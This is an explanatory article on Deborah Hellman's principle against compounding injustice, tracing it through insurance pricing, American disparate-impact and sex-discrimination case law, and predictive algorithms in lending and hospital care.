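# Deborah Hellman on compounding injustice and decisions based on big data

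## What it means to compound an injustice

In moral and legal philosophy, to compound an injustice is to worsen the harm of an earlier injustice while taking that injustice, or its effects, as a reason for acting. For example, a life insurer does this if it charges a woman more because a partner has abused her and abuse victims are more likely to die during the term of a policy. The insurer had no part in the abuse and may have calculated the risk correctly, but the American legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that it still has a moral reason not to charge the higher price. Her general claim, which she calls the anti-compounding injustice principle (ACI), is that if an action would compound a prior injustice, that is a moral reason against it.

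Hellman, who trained in both philosophy and law, teaches at the University of Virginia. In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* she argued that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans them. She has since adopted the pluralist view that discrimination can be wrong for several reasons, one of which is that it compounds injustice.

Hellman wrote about the insurance example in a 1997 law review article, before formulating the principle, and asked whether an actuarially fair price is a fair one. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2018) argued for a general duty, drawing on a 1969 American court ruling on seniority rules. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (Hellman 2020) used the idea to explain when the American constitution allows the state to classify people by sex. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2023), on predictive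 algorithms, circulated as a full draft from July 2020, and the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* put it online in 2023 and printed it in 2024. By then, *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson 2021) had set out a rival account, and Hellman had replied in the same journal volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* now covers both the principle and Eidelson's alternative.

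All of these works use a few terms from law and statistics. *Disparate treatment*, or direct discrimination, means treating people differently on the basis of a protected trait such as race or sex, for example by refusing to interview women. *Disparate impact*, or indirect discrimination, arises when a neutral rule disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, as when white applicants tend to score higher than Black applicants on a hiring test. The statistical terms are *target trait* and *proxy*. A law school wants students with a talent for legal reasoning but cannot observe that talent before they arrive, so it looks at their admissions test scores. The talent is the target trait and the score is the proxy. A protected trait can also be a proxy. A lender that uses sex to predict who will repay a loan engages in disparate treatment, however accurate the prediction.

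Past injustice may create obligations of several kinds. People may have to work toward juster institutions, compensate victims for the harm they suffered, and treat victims in a certain way when dealing with them now, as customers, job applicants or prisoners. Hellman's principle belongs to this last, "present-centered" kind, which has had much less attention than reform or compensation. To isolate it, Hellman's July 2020 draft of *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* starts from someone who has already made reasonable efforts at both. Hellman holds that even for this person, it matters whether someone they deal with is a victim of injustice. The principle therefore requires less than a programme of reparations would, but it applies to more people, including those who neither caused the injustice nor gained from it.

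### The two conditions

The definition has two parts, and an action must satisfy both. Under the *amplification condition*, the action must add to the harm of the earlier injustice or entrench it. Under the *engagement condition*, which Hellman calls "mixing", the actor must take the injustice or its effects as a reason for acting. "Injustice" here means a wrong that someone did to the victim, as opposed to a misfortune such as an inherited disease. (Hellman leaves open whether there is a parallel reason not to compound misfortune. She is simply more confident about injustice.)

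Hellman chose the word "compound" for two of its meanings. To compound a problem is to make it worse, and a compound is a mixture of elements. The higher premium is such a mixture because it took both the batterer's violence and the insurer's pricing rule to produce it.

Each condition rules out some cases. A refuge that admits women because their partners have abused them takes the abuse as its reason for acting, but it does not compound the injustice because it lessens the harm. A landlord who raises the rent of a whole building may leave an abused tenant worse off, but this does not compound the injustice either, because the abuse played no part in the decision. Without the engagement condition, nearly everyone who made life harder for a victim would be guilty of compounding.

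The engagement condition also determines who is responsible for the added harm. The batterer remains responsible for the battery and, presumably, for much of what follows from it. Hellman holds that an actor who engages with the injustice "sufficiently" takes on some of the responsibility for any worsening its own action causes. She concedes that this is rough because "sufficiently" is vague, and she uses her cases to make it more precise.

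### The cases

Amy is a victim of domestic abuse. A life insurer sets its prices by the likelihood that a customer will die during the policy period, and Amy's is above average. She cannot lower the price by leaving her abuser, since women who leave are at especially high risk of being killed. If the insurer charges her the accurate rate, it directly satisfies the engagement condition, because her status as a victim is an input to the price. It also satisfies the amplification condition. The injustice, in Hellman's phrase, "takes on a second life", because the abuse that has already harmed Amy physically and emotionally now costs her money as well.

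The second case involves the state rather than a private company, and liberty rather than money. A state plans to release prisoners early if they are unlikely to offend again, and it finds that a history of suffering child abuse is highly predictive of reoffending. According to Eidelson's account of the 2018 chapter, Hellman thinks the state has "a strong reason" to leave this history out of its model. In her 2020 version, the abuse has left a prisoner named Charles prone to violent outbursts. Keeping him in prison for that reason adds years of confinement to what he suffered as a child. In this case, though, there is also a weighty reason against release, because Charles may hurt somebody. Hellman says that the interests of anyone he might hurt count as well, and she does not claim that the state must let him go.

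Both cases rest on an intuition, as Hellman acknowledges. She hopes the reader shares her sense that something is amiss when an accurate prediction counts a person's victimisation against them. For support she cites a 2019 study by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat of how American policymakers judged the use of credit scores in pricing car insurance. The scores do predict claims, but the policymakers wanted to know why. Those who thought that people careless with money are also careless drivers approved of the practice. Others wanted it prohibited because they thought that poverty gives people weak credit and also leads them to file small claims that richer drivers would not bother with. The study is good evidence that people care about the cause behind a correlation. It is weaker evidence for the ACI in particular, since Kiviat's own summary of the findings includes "bad luck or the inequities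 of history", and bad luck is not injustice. Hellman also grants that a widely shared intuition may still be mistaken.

The 2018 chapter also describes a case in which someone amplifies the harm of an injustice without necessarily compounding the injustice. An entrepreneur opens a business down the street from a competitor who is struggling because of a recent robbery. The new shop will take customers from the victim, so it amplifies the harm of the robbery. But as Eidelson reports the case, the entrepreneur does not compound the injustice unless the robbery or the difficulties it caused are a reason for opening the business now. If one entrepreneur picked the street for its foot traffic and another picked it because the competitor was struggling, they may do identical damage, but only the second compounds an injustice. Eidelson has doubts about whether an actor's reasons can matter this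 much.

Motives are often mixed, and the political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen allows for this when he restates the idea in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*. In his version, facts resulting from the prior injustice need only be part of one's reason for imposing the further disadvantage. An entrepreneur who liked both the foot traffic and the neighbour's weakness would then count as compounding the robbery.

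In most decisions, unlike Amy's, the rule does not refer to the injustice itself. Aliyah went to school in a poor neighbourhood where the schools were bad because the state had distributed resources unjustly. She lacks the skills that many employers want. An employer rejects her because somebody else can do the job better, not because she suffered an educational injustice. The employer may know nothing about her school.

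One could say that this breaks the link, so that the rejection is a further harm of the unjust schooling and only the state is responsible for it. Hellman finds that conclusion "too forgiving of the role the employer plays". She agrees that the employer is less responsible than the state, but it still chooses the hiring criteria and their weights, and does so against a background of unjust schooling that it cannot ignore. Her engagement condition therefore covers both the fact of the injustice, as with Amy, and its immediate effects, as with Aliyah.

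Hellman's 2018 definition already included effects. The draft adds the word "immediate" and an argument for including effects. If only the fact of victimisation counted, the principle would, as Hellman notes, seldom apply, because few employers or banks ask about victimisation as such. If effects count too, the principle applies to any decision based on skills, income or health that injustice has shaped.

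This broad reach makes the contrast between a participant and a bystander less clear than it is in the insurance case. Amy's insurer knows that she is an abuse victim and uses that knowledge. Aliyah's employer responds to her lack of skill, which happens to have an unjust history. By the same reasoning, an entrepreneur who noticed only that the shop next door was weak, and never heard of the robbery, would have taken an effect of the injustice as a reason for opening. Hellman also doesn't offer a test of when an effect stops being immediate. Poor schooling leads to poor skills, which lead to low pay, which may lead to bad credit and bad health, and someone could base a decision on any of these.

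Amy and Aliyah also suffered different kinds of wrong. Amy's is mainly *noncomparative*, because assaulting her is wrong regardless of how other people fare. Aliyah's is mainly *comparative*, because she received less support for her education than other children did, without adequate justification. The distinction is not sharp, since women suffer domestic violence disproportionately, which gives Amy's case a comparative side, and Aliyah may have received less than every member of a political community is entitled to. Hellman holds that later actors can compound wrongs of either kind.

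### How strong the reason is

The 2018 chapter has "duty" in its title, and its abstract says that policies which compound prior injustice are wrong for that reason, which sounds like a prohibition. In her later work, Hellman prefers the language of reasons. According to the abstract of the published article, the fact that an action will compound a prior injustice "counts as a reason ...". Philosophers call such a reason *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts for or against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. The change of vocabulary is probably smaller than it looks, since Eidelson reads the 2018 duty as a pro tanto wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that other reasons can outweigh the reason against compounding injustice.

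The reason against compounding an injustice can be outweighed, as an example that an anonymous reviewer suggested to Hellman shows. Suppose that people who have suffered domestic abuse are more likely to become abusive themselves, and that someone is living with an abusive partner who has such a past. Leaving would meet both conditions for compounding an injustice. The partner's abusive behaviour is an effect of the old injustice and also the reason for leaving, and the break-up would add to what the partner has already suffered. Hellman says that one need not stay, given the danger. The partner's history still weighs against leaving, though, or in favour of giving the partner time to find help for the trauma.

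Some readers will doubt that a person in danger has any such reason to stay. Hellman can reply that the person may have a reason to stay even if it is far too weak to justify staying. But the example shows that she is committed to saying the reason is present in every case that fits the definition, including those where nobody would act on it.

The weight of the reason against compounding injustice depends on the case. An actor seldom knows for certain that injustice explains a person's situation, and Hellman accepts that the reason is stronger when the action is more likely to compound injustice. The importance of the competing reasons matters too. For Aliyah, one would have to ask what the job is and what would follow from hiring someone less qualified, and the answer will differ between a surgical post and a sales post. Hellman admits that in hiring and lending the principle may change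 the decision only for applicants who fall just short of their competitors or of the cut-off for a loan.

Hellman still thinks the ACI is worth having. Many people feel that employers and admissions officers should favour a slightly less qualified applicant from a historically disadvantaged group, and the ACI gives a new explanation of why. She also believes that recognising a reason has moral significance even when other reasons outweigh it, though she says little about what that significance is. If a bank refuses a loan with regret, the applicant still doesn't get the loan. The better case for recognition is practical. Employers who recognise a reason not to compound injustice have grounds to look for another way of choosing that they would otherwise lack.

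### Why insurers need a common rule

Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough in Amy's case that the insurer should not charge her more. But an insurer acting alone may be unable to afford this. If it charges abuse victims the average rate when their risk is above average, it loses money on them. It could cover the loss by charging every customer a little more, but then the other customers could find a cheaper policy elsewhere.

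A hypothetical insurer has 100 customers. Ninety-five have expected claims of $100 a year each, and the other five, who are abuse victims, have expected claims of $300 each. The total is $11,000, so the insurer breaks even by charging everyone $110. A competitor that prices by risk can offer the 95 a policy for $100. If they all leave, the first insurer loses $190 on each of the five remaining customers. It must then raise their price or close, so its refusal to charge the victims more helps them only briefly.

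This is why Hellman turns to legislation. If a law forbids every insurer to price by abuse history, no competitor can gain an advantage by doing so, and the cost is spread in small amounts across all policyholders. Hellman cites a 2015 law review article by Emily Wilson, who counted forty-two American states with laws prohibiting at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

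Such laws fit the principle well but do not prove it, since a legislature might pass one simply so that women will not hide abuse from doctors and the police for fear of a higher premium. Somebody also has to pay for the added risk, and Hellman notes that support for a ban depends on whether one thinks policyholders should share the cost of such harm. In Amy's case, most people would probably say they should, because ten dollars from each of the others is little compared with tripling the premium of a woman who differs from them only in that someone beat her. Hellman regards these statutes as a supplement to discrimination law, which does not deal with past injustices unrelated to the mistreatment of protected groups.

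## What the principle explains in discrimination law

The principle might explain state bans on charging abuse victims more for insurance, but Hellman first developed it to account for a larger part of the law, the law on disparate impact. She took the idea from the Fifth Circuit's *Local 189, United Papermakers and Paperworkers v. United States* (1969), a federal appeals court ruling about promotions at a Louisiana paper mill.

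### The paper mill

The Crown Zellerbach company employed about 950 white and 250 Black workers at its mill in Bogalusa. It arranged jobs in ladders, where each job prepared workers for the next. Until 1964 some ladders were for white workers only and others for Black workers only, and with few exceptions the lowest white job paid more than the highest Black one. Under a rule called job seniority, a vacancy went to whichever bidder had spent longest in the job just below it.

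Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, began to apply to the company in July 1965. Six months later the company merged the ladders, mostly by attaching the Black ones to the bottom of the white ones, and kept job seniority. The seniority rule did not mention race. But a Black worker with twenty years at the mill could lose a promotion to a white worker with two, because years in the old Black jobs did not count and the company had barred him from the jobs that did.

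The company and the white union argued that the discrimination had ended with the merger and that only its unavoidable after-effects remained. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, saying that whenever such a worker bid against a white colleague, "the old racial classification reasserts itself". It upheld an order that the company count total years at the mill whenever a Black worker hired before the merger was competing for a job. The order applied only to future vacancies, so nobody had to give up a job he already held. Everyone still had to move up one job at a time and be able to do the work.

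The court did not think that employers must undo every effect of past discrimination. It observed that an employer could require secretaries to type, even though Black people who had attended segregated schools might never have learned how. It contrasted this with a rule it had struck down, under which an all-white union of asbestos workers admitted only members' sons and other close relatives. The difference was business necessity, since a secretary has to type but a person can learn the asbestos trade without a relative in the union. Job seniority at the mill was not necessary either, and even the defendants' chief expert witness said that it was not the only safe or efficient way to run promotions.

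Hellman quotes the court's remark that a system like the mill's "necessarily carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present". This is close to her idea that an injustice can take on a second life. But Crown Zellerbach had itself committed the original discrimination, and the court framed its rule for employers and unions that "discriminated in the past". Hellman drops that condition. The case therefore supports the claim that a neutral rule can renew an old wrong, but she has to rely on her other examples for the further claim that this matters even when somebody else committed the wrong.

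The ruling on seniority did not last. According to *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII*, a 2022 article, courts from 1965 to 1976 demanded strict proof of business necessity even for seniority rules. But in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems even if they perpetuate discrimination from before the Act. Employers could still be liable for the disparate impact of other practices, such as hiring tests.

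### Tests and business necessity

Suppose an employer hires by a written test on which white applicants tend to score higher than Black applicants, and unjust schooling caused the gap. A Black applicant who fails because her school taught her badly is in the same position as Aliyah, and an employer who rejects her compounds the injustice. As Eidelson summarises the 2018 chapter, Hellman claims that the stronger the correlation between race and score, the more likely it is that any given Black applicant who fails is a victim of compounding. She does not claim that every such applicant is a victim, since some would have failed anyway.

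In a hypothetical case, 30 of every 100 white applicants and 60 of every 100 Black applicants fail, and unjust schooling accounts for the whole difference. Then 30 of the 60 Black applicants who failed would otherwise have passed, so the chance that the employer has compounded an injustice against any one of them is one in two. If only 40 Black applicants fail, the chance is ten in 40, or one in four. The employer cannot tell which applicants would otherwise have passed, but it can see the gap between the groups' failure rates, so a principle about wrongs to individuals can support a law that begins by comparing groups.

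The argument depends on what caused the gap, because even a wide gap would not be evidence of compounding if its cause were innocent. The argument also supports complaints that the law does not recognise. A white applicant from an equally neglected school has the same moral complaint against the employer, but the racial gap in scores gives him no legal claim. Hellman therefore ends her chapter by asking whether compounding injustice is a reason to call the wrong "discrimination" at all.

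An employer can defend a test that has a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity. In Hellman's reading, this defence allows other reasons to outweigh the reason against compounding injustice. The unjust origin of an applicant's poor skills is a reason to discount them, but the employer also has good reasons to want skilled staff, both for its own sake and for the sake of others, such as customers. By requiring a justification, the law rules out policies that compound injustice without a weighty enough reason. In the case of the typing requirement, the reason against compounding injustice would then still apply but be outweighed.

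How closely the defence fits the principle depends on what an employer has to prove. Eidelson distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of indirect discrimination law. In the weaker form, an employer need only show that the test is the best means to its ordinary goals, such as profit, and never has to sacrifice profit to avoid the disparity. In the stronger form, the benefit must be large enough to justify the harm, so a test that raised profits only trivially could pass under the weaker form and fail under the stronger. Only the stronger form involves the weighing that Hellman's principle requires.

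### Why sex predicts

Hellman's 2020 article, *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, applies the principle to laws that openly classify people by sex. The equal protection clause of the American constitution forbids the government from doing this in most cases. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use sentencing software that took a defendant's sex into account, but left the equal protection question open. Hellman argues that existing doctrine does not clearly answer such questions.

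Courts usually look at how well sex predicts the target trait. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving, but the Court held that being male was too poor a proxy for drunk driving. Hellman objects that nobody has said how good a proxy has to be. Courts also condemn "stereotypes", but they use the word for generalisations that are too broad, out of date, restrictive of people's freedom or demeaning, and these are different faults.

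Hellman would instead have courts ask whether past injustice plausibly explains why sex predicts the trait and, if so, whether using sex as a proxy would compound that injustice. If the answer to both is yes, the court should presume that the classification is unconstitutional. A classification that helps to dismantle an injustice does not compound it, so this objection would not apply.

In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of a dead person's estate. Hellman accepts that men at the time were probably more likely to have the financial skills for this. The likely reason is that women had faced barriers to acquiring them. If the state then passed over women for lacking these skills, it would deny them another opportunity because of those they had already lost. Hellman also borrows the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's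 point that in a more sexist society, where women had even less financial education, sex would have predicted financial skill better, but the law would have been no more justified. This is a powerful objection to judging such laws by accuracy alone, since a deeper injustice can make a prediction more accurate.

Hellman gives a similar account of *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). The armed forces paid allowances for servicemen's wives automatically, but servicewomen had to prove that their husbands depended on them. Wives were probably more often dependent than husbands, partly because injustice had kept women out of paid work.

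Courts are more lenient when a law reflects what they call "real differences" between the sexes, by which they usually mean biological ones. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made it easier for an unmarried American mother than for an unmarried American father to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. The Court reasoned that a mother is always present at the birth, while a father may not be. In Hellman's view, biology matters here only because, if it explains a correlation, injustice probably does not.

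This gives courts a reason to check whether biology explains the difference. In *Michael M. v. Superior Court* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that punished men but not women for sex with a person below the age of consent, reasoning that the risk of pregnancy already deterred young women. Hellman replies that young women also faced social penalties for sex that young men did not, so it is hard to attribute the difference to biology alone. In *Rostker v. Goldberg* (1981), the Court allowed male-only draft registration because another law kept women out of combat, so the "real" difference came from law rather than biology.

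The two questions also help with a puzzle about the Virginia Military Institute, a state college. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the college could not exclude women, but indicated that it could adjust its physical training for them. Both policies classify by sex, and sex predicts both interest in a military college and physical strength. Hellman argues that few women wanted to attend partly because society had taught them that military careers were for men, so excluding them compounds an injustice. Injustice is less likely to explain the difference in strength. Even if it did, separate standards would probably open opportunities to women, and so would not compound the injustice.

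Men brought many of the leading sex discrimination cases, which is awkward for a theory about victims of past injustice. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), a man successfully challenged a state nursing school's policy of admitting only women. Hellman replies that men who wanted to be nurses may also have suffered injustice, because people regarded nursing as women's work. She adds that a plaintiff must have been harmed by the policy but need not be a victim of the original injustice. That may be sound constitutional law, but it weakens the link to the moral principle, which concerns what an actor does to the victim of an injustice.

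Eidelson suggests that the sex cases may rest on a concern about the future instead. He cites *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), in which the Supreme Court objected to discrimination that serves to "ratify and perpetuate" stereotypes about men and women. On this reading, Idaho's law was objectionable because it would help to keep finance a male occupation. The nursing case is also easier to explain, since a women-only school reinforces the idea that nursing is for women, whoever brings the lawsuit. Eidelson grants that Hellman's account of these cases could survive his objections to her wider theory, because a law that uses sex as a proxy does make use of an unjust pattern. The decisions don't settle which account is right, since in the passage he quotes the Court also warns against perpetuating "historical patterns of discrimination", which fits both.

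### Where the law and the principle come apart

Some indirect discrimination does not compound injustice. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court recognised a claim of indirect sex discrimination against a minimum height for prison guards. The rule excluded far more women than men, but women's shorter average height is not the result of a wrong done to them. Eidelson, who uses this example, notes that Hellman accepts the general point. In 2018 she claimed only that policies with a disparate impact sometimes compound injustice. The principle therefore cannot be the whole basis of disparate-impact law, and something else must explain what is wrong with the height rule.

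Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre makes a related argument in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2020). Lippert-Rasmussen regards indirect discrimination as a side effect of earlier direct discrimination, but Cossette-Lefebvre replies that it can occur without any. He provisionally defines an act as indirectly discriminatory if it unjustifiably disadvantages a relevant group and involves no bias or intent against that group, a definition that does not refer to history. Hellman can accept this because she does not define indirect discrimination by its origins. Her principle also requires an earlier injustice, which need not be discrimination. For example, a state that underfunded schools without regard to race could still have wronged their pupils.

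The constitution creates the opposite difficulty, because it permits much compounding. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a lifetime preference for veterans in state jobs. Few women were veterans, since the armed forces had largely excluded them, and because of the preference they now lost out on civilian jobs too. The Court allowed it because Massachusetts had not adopted the rule to exclude women. Hellman gives two replies. The first is that the ban on classifying by sex still prevents much compounding, because an employer who cannot observe in advance how many hours an applicant will work might otherwise use sex to predict it. The second is that, where the conflict remains, she thinks constitutional doctrine should change to allow disparate-impact claims. The second reply weakens one of her arguments for the principle, which is that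 it fits the decisions.

American law is stricter about disparate treatment than about disparate impact, and Hellman explains this with her view that discrimination can be wrong for more than one reason. Classifying people by race or sex often compounds injustice and usually demeans them as well. A neutral rule may compound injustice just as much, but it is much less likely to demean. The legal distinction therefore makes some sense, although she thinks a thorough commitment to the principle would favour stronger protection against disparate impact than American law gives.

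Hellman credits her pluralism to the philosopher Sophia Moreau, who disagrees with her about how much the distinction matters. In her chapter *Indirect Discrimination*, Moreau argues that a neutral rule can wrong people in the same ways as an explicit one, by subordinating them, restricting their freedom to decide how to live, or denying them a basic good. A pluralist could condemn the height rule in *Dothard* for reasons like these.

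Federal support for disparate-impact law has shrunk since Hellman wrote. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal money. Neither measure repealed the provision Congress added to Title VII in 1991 that lets workers sue employers over disparate impact. These changes affect how often the law will stop an employer from compounding an injustice, but not whether the employer has a moral reason to avoid doing so, since that reason was never supposed to depend on the law.

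## How the principle applies to predictive algorithms

A predictive algorithm estimates something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan, from patterns in data about other people. Critics of these algorithms usually worry that biased data make some people look worse than they are. Hellman thinks biased data are only part of the problem, because a decision-maker can compound an injustice even with correct data.

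### Two ways injustice enters data

Hellman calls the first kind *accuracy-affecting injustice*, because it makes the data wrong about the people they describe. Suppose an employer builds a hiring algorithm from past employees' records, using managers' reviews to measure performance. If the managers rated women below men who did equally good work, the records understate the women's performance, and the algorithm will favour men. Arrest records have a similar flaw, because the number of arrests depends on where the police look for crime as well as on how much crime people commit. If officers watch Black residents more closely, the records overstate any link between race and crime.

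Data also contain errors that have nothing to do with injustice. No employer can measure directly whether someone is a good employee, and every substitute measure will misjudge some people. Errors that result from injustice fall mostly on groups that are already disadvantaged. Hellman expects that if these errors were corrected, the remaining ones would be spread more evenly.

The second kind, *non-accuracy-affecting injustice*, changes people's circumstances, which the data then describe correctly. If racial discrimination has pushed Black workers into badly paid jobs, a database that lists their low wages is accurate. If a state has unjustly underfunded the schools in poor neighbourhoods, records showing that their pupils are less prepared for work are accurate too. Eidelson makes the same distinction, between forces that bias the data and forces that bias the facts.

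Better measurement can fix the first problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of predicting reoffending from arrests for violent crime instead of arrests for any crime, because researchers think uneven policing distorts the violent-crime figures less. This change improves the prediction and avoids compounding the injustice of the policing. But more careful measurement does not help a worker whose low wage is already in the database, just as a more careful estimate of risk does not help Amy, the abused woman in Hellman's insurance example.

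Individual fairness, the standard some computer scientists use to require that an algorithm treat similar people similarly, does not help either. The underpaid worker and the fairly paid one are no longer similar in the way that matters to a lender. Hellman also expects the first kind of injustice to become less common as data collection improves, which would make the second a larger share of the problem.

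### Darnell's loan application

Hellman's main example for algorithms is Darnell, a Black man who wants a loan to buy a house. Employers have been less willing to interview him because of his name, and less willing to hire him after an interview, so he earns less than he would have without discrimination. His lender knows that judging applicants mainly by income excludes many Black people. It therefore uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment and replaces income with credit history, health and marital status.

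The new predictors may not help Darnell. His credit history may be poor because his salary is low, or because an earlier lender exploited him. The stress of discrimination may have damaged his health. Men with low salaries are also less likely to marry, so the discrimination may have affected his marital status. If the lender refuses him on these grounds, it bases its decision on the effects of discrimination, and he loses a house as well as pay.

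Hellman made up this set of predictors as an illustration, and suggests that a real lender would be more likely to use rent and utility payments, education or occupation. These could also reflect past discrimination, which might explain why someone went to a two-year college instead of a four-year one, or why they fell behind on the rent. She argues that removing income from the model does not remove the effects of whatever lowered the income. She does not conclude that lenders should stop looking for new predictors, which might bring credit to people who have never had it.

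The example also raises a problem for Hellman's definition, which covers an injustice and its "immediate" effects. Employers' discrimination lowered Darnell's pay, and his low pay then made marriage less likely, so his marital status is at least two steps away from the injustice. Hellman still counts it as a direct effect, but if it is one, the word "immediate" excludes very little.

Hellman distinguishes two ways a prediction can compound injustice. In the *direct case*, a protected trait predicts the target trait because of injustice. For example, women might be worse credit risks because employers pay them less than men for comparable work, and a lender might use sex to predict repayment. American law already forbids lenders from using sex this way. In the *indirect case*, the lender uses a neutral proxy, such as income, that is linked to the protected trait because of injustice. A lender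 that deletes sex from its data but keeps income can therefore still compound injustice indirectly.

The two cases affect different people. A lender that uses sex as a proxy marks down every woman, including those who are well paid and have never lost income to discrimination, whereas a lender that uses income marks down only low earners, some of whom would have earned more in a just society. The link between sex and income, like the racial gap in test scores, is therefore best understood as evidence that some applicants are victims of injustice.

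### A lender with correct data

An invented example shows how large the problem can be even when every figure is accurate. A lender receives 1,000 applications from one group and approves everyone who earns more than a set cut-off. Only 400 of the applicants do, but 600 would have without wage discrimination. In every group, 90% of people above the cut-off repay their loans, compared with 70% of people below it.

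| | With wage discrimination | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the cut-off | 400 | 600 |
| Applicants below the cut-off | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay a loan | 780 | 820 |
| Would default on a loan | 220 | 180 |

The lender has recorded every income correctly, and people below the cut-off do default three times as often. Even so, 200 of its 600 refusals result from discrimination. The lender cannot tell which 200, because an applicant whom employers underpaid looks the same in the data as one who would have earned little anyway.

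This is one form of what can be called the knowledge problem. The other, which Hellman mainly addresses, is that the lender may doubt whether discrimination explains the income gap at all. She responds to the objection that the unjust origin of a correlation is only a supposition by arguing that supposition is enough, since anyone who has to act must go by the best evidence available. Doubt weakens the reason against an action but does not remove it. She allows that public policy may require more certainty than an individual decision.

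Her answer can also apply to the doubt about individuals. If the lender is sure that discrimination explains the gap, the chance that any one refusal compounds an injustice is one in three. If it is only three-quarters sure, the chance is one in four. Either way, it has a weaker reason in each case than Amy's insurer, which knows what happened to her. But a lender that is sure about the cause knows that its policy as a whole will turn away 200 people because of discrimination, even if it can't tell which people they are.

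The lender can also narrow the search. If discrimination took at most a tenth off anybody's pay, all 200 earn within a tenth of the cut-off, so a review of applicants just below it would include them all. It would also include some other people, and lending to everyone in the group would lose the lender money if they default as often as everyone else below the cut-off.

Hellman writes in the abstract of her published article that more accurate data will not mitigate this kind of unfairness. In the example, that is true of the income figures, which are already correct, but better predictions could reduce the unfairness. Suppose the lender could foresee exactly who would default, and that low pay causes the additional defaults. It would then refuse 220 people instead of 600. Without discrimination it would have refused 180, so discrimination would account for 40 refusals instead of 200. Further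 accuracy could not help those 40, because they would fail to repay.

### The health-care algorithm

The best-known real case of an algorithm that disadvantaged Black people because of past injustice comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Without using race, the software predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year and treated that cost as a measure of need.

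The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital with their medical records. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

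The software did, though, predict costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes care harder to get even for people with insurance, and discrimination or mistrust between doctors and patients.

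*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this as an example of compounding injustice. The health system had given Black patients less care than they needed, and hospitals then took the resulting low spending as a reason to give them less care again. The case meets both of Hellman's conditions, but it is less clear which of her two kinds of injustice it involves.

Whether the injustice affected accuracy depends on the target trait. If the hospitals wanted to predict spending, their data were correct and the injustice was non-accuracy-affecting. If they wanted to predict need, spending was a poor measure of it, and worse for Black patients than for white ones, which fits Hellman's description of accuracy-affecting injustice. The second description is better because the programme's purpose was to help patients with complex needs, although it also aimed partly to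 save money. Eidelson puts the case in a separate category, as a mistake about which outcome to predict.

The remedy supports this reading. The researchers and the software's manufacturer kept the same model but had it predict a mixture of health and cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the original version. The new version cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A better measure of illness served the hospitals' own purpose, so they did not have to overlook any true difference between patients. The case is strong evidence that a correct record can be a misleading proxy, but it does not test Hellman's more controversial claim that an actor has a reason to discount a true and relevant difference.

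It also shows that an unjust history can count in a person's favour. Once the software predicts illness, a patient whom poverty or discrimination has made sicker is more likely to receive help. The hospital then responds to an effect of injustice in a way that reduces the harm, as the refuge does when it admits abused women.

### What Hellman asks of developers

Hellman advises people who build algorithms to treat accuracy as only one part of fairness. They should look for traits that predict the target trait and also reduce the disparate impact on historically disadvantaged groups. She thinks they must build this aim into the algorithm explicitly, because a search for the best predictors will not otherwise avoid those that reflect past injustice. If good predictors with a less unjust history exist, she adds, this requirement should reduce performance only slightly. She takes a large reduction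 to show how much the original algorithm risked compounding injustice.

Developers can follow part of this advice by checking their proxies. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a 2026 paper, proposes that they ask what the predicted outcome measures, and for whom, before a hospital starts using an algorithm. This check would have revealed the problem with health costs, but it would not reveal a problem with the income figures in the loan example, because those measure exactly what the lender takes them to measure.

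Searching for different predictors also has a limit that Hellman does not discuss. It works well when injustice has affected only the predictor, as when discrimination lowers people's salaries but they repay as reliably as anyone else, and less well when injustice has also affected the target trait. In the loan example, low pay causes 40 additional people to default, and any predictor good enough to identify them will pick up the effects of discrimination. The lender can avoid turning them down only by making some loans that it expects to lose money on.

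A smaller disparate impact also does not always mean less injustice. A new predictor might narrow the gap between Black and white applicants while still penalising poor applicants of every race for having attended bad schools. Developers following the principle closely would have to examine where each predictor comes from and how it affects legally protected groups.

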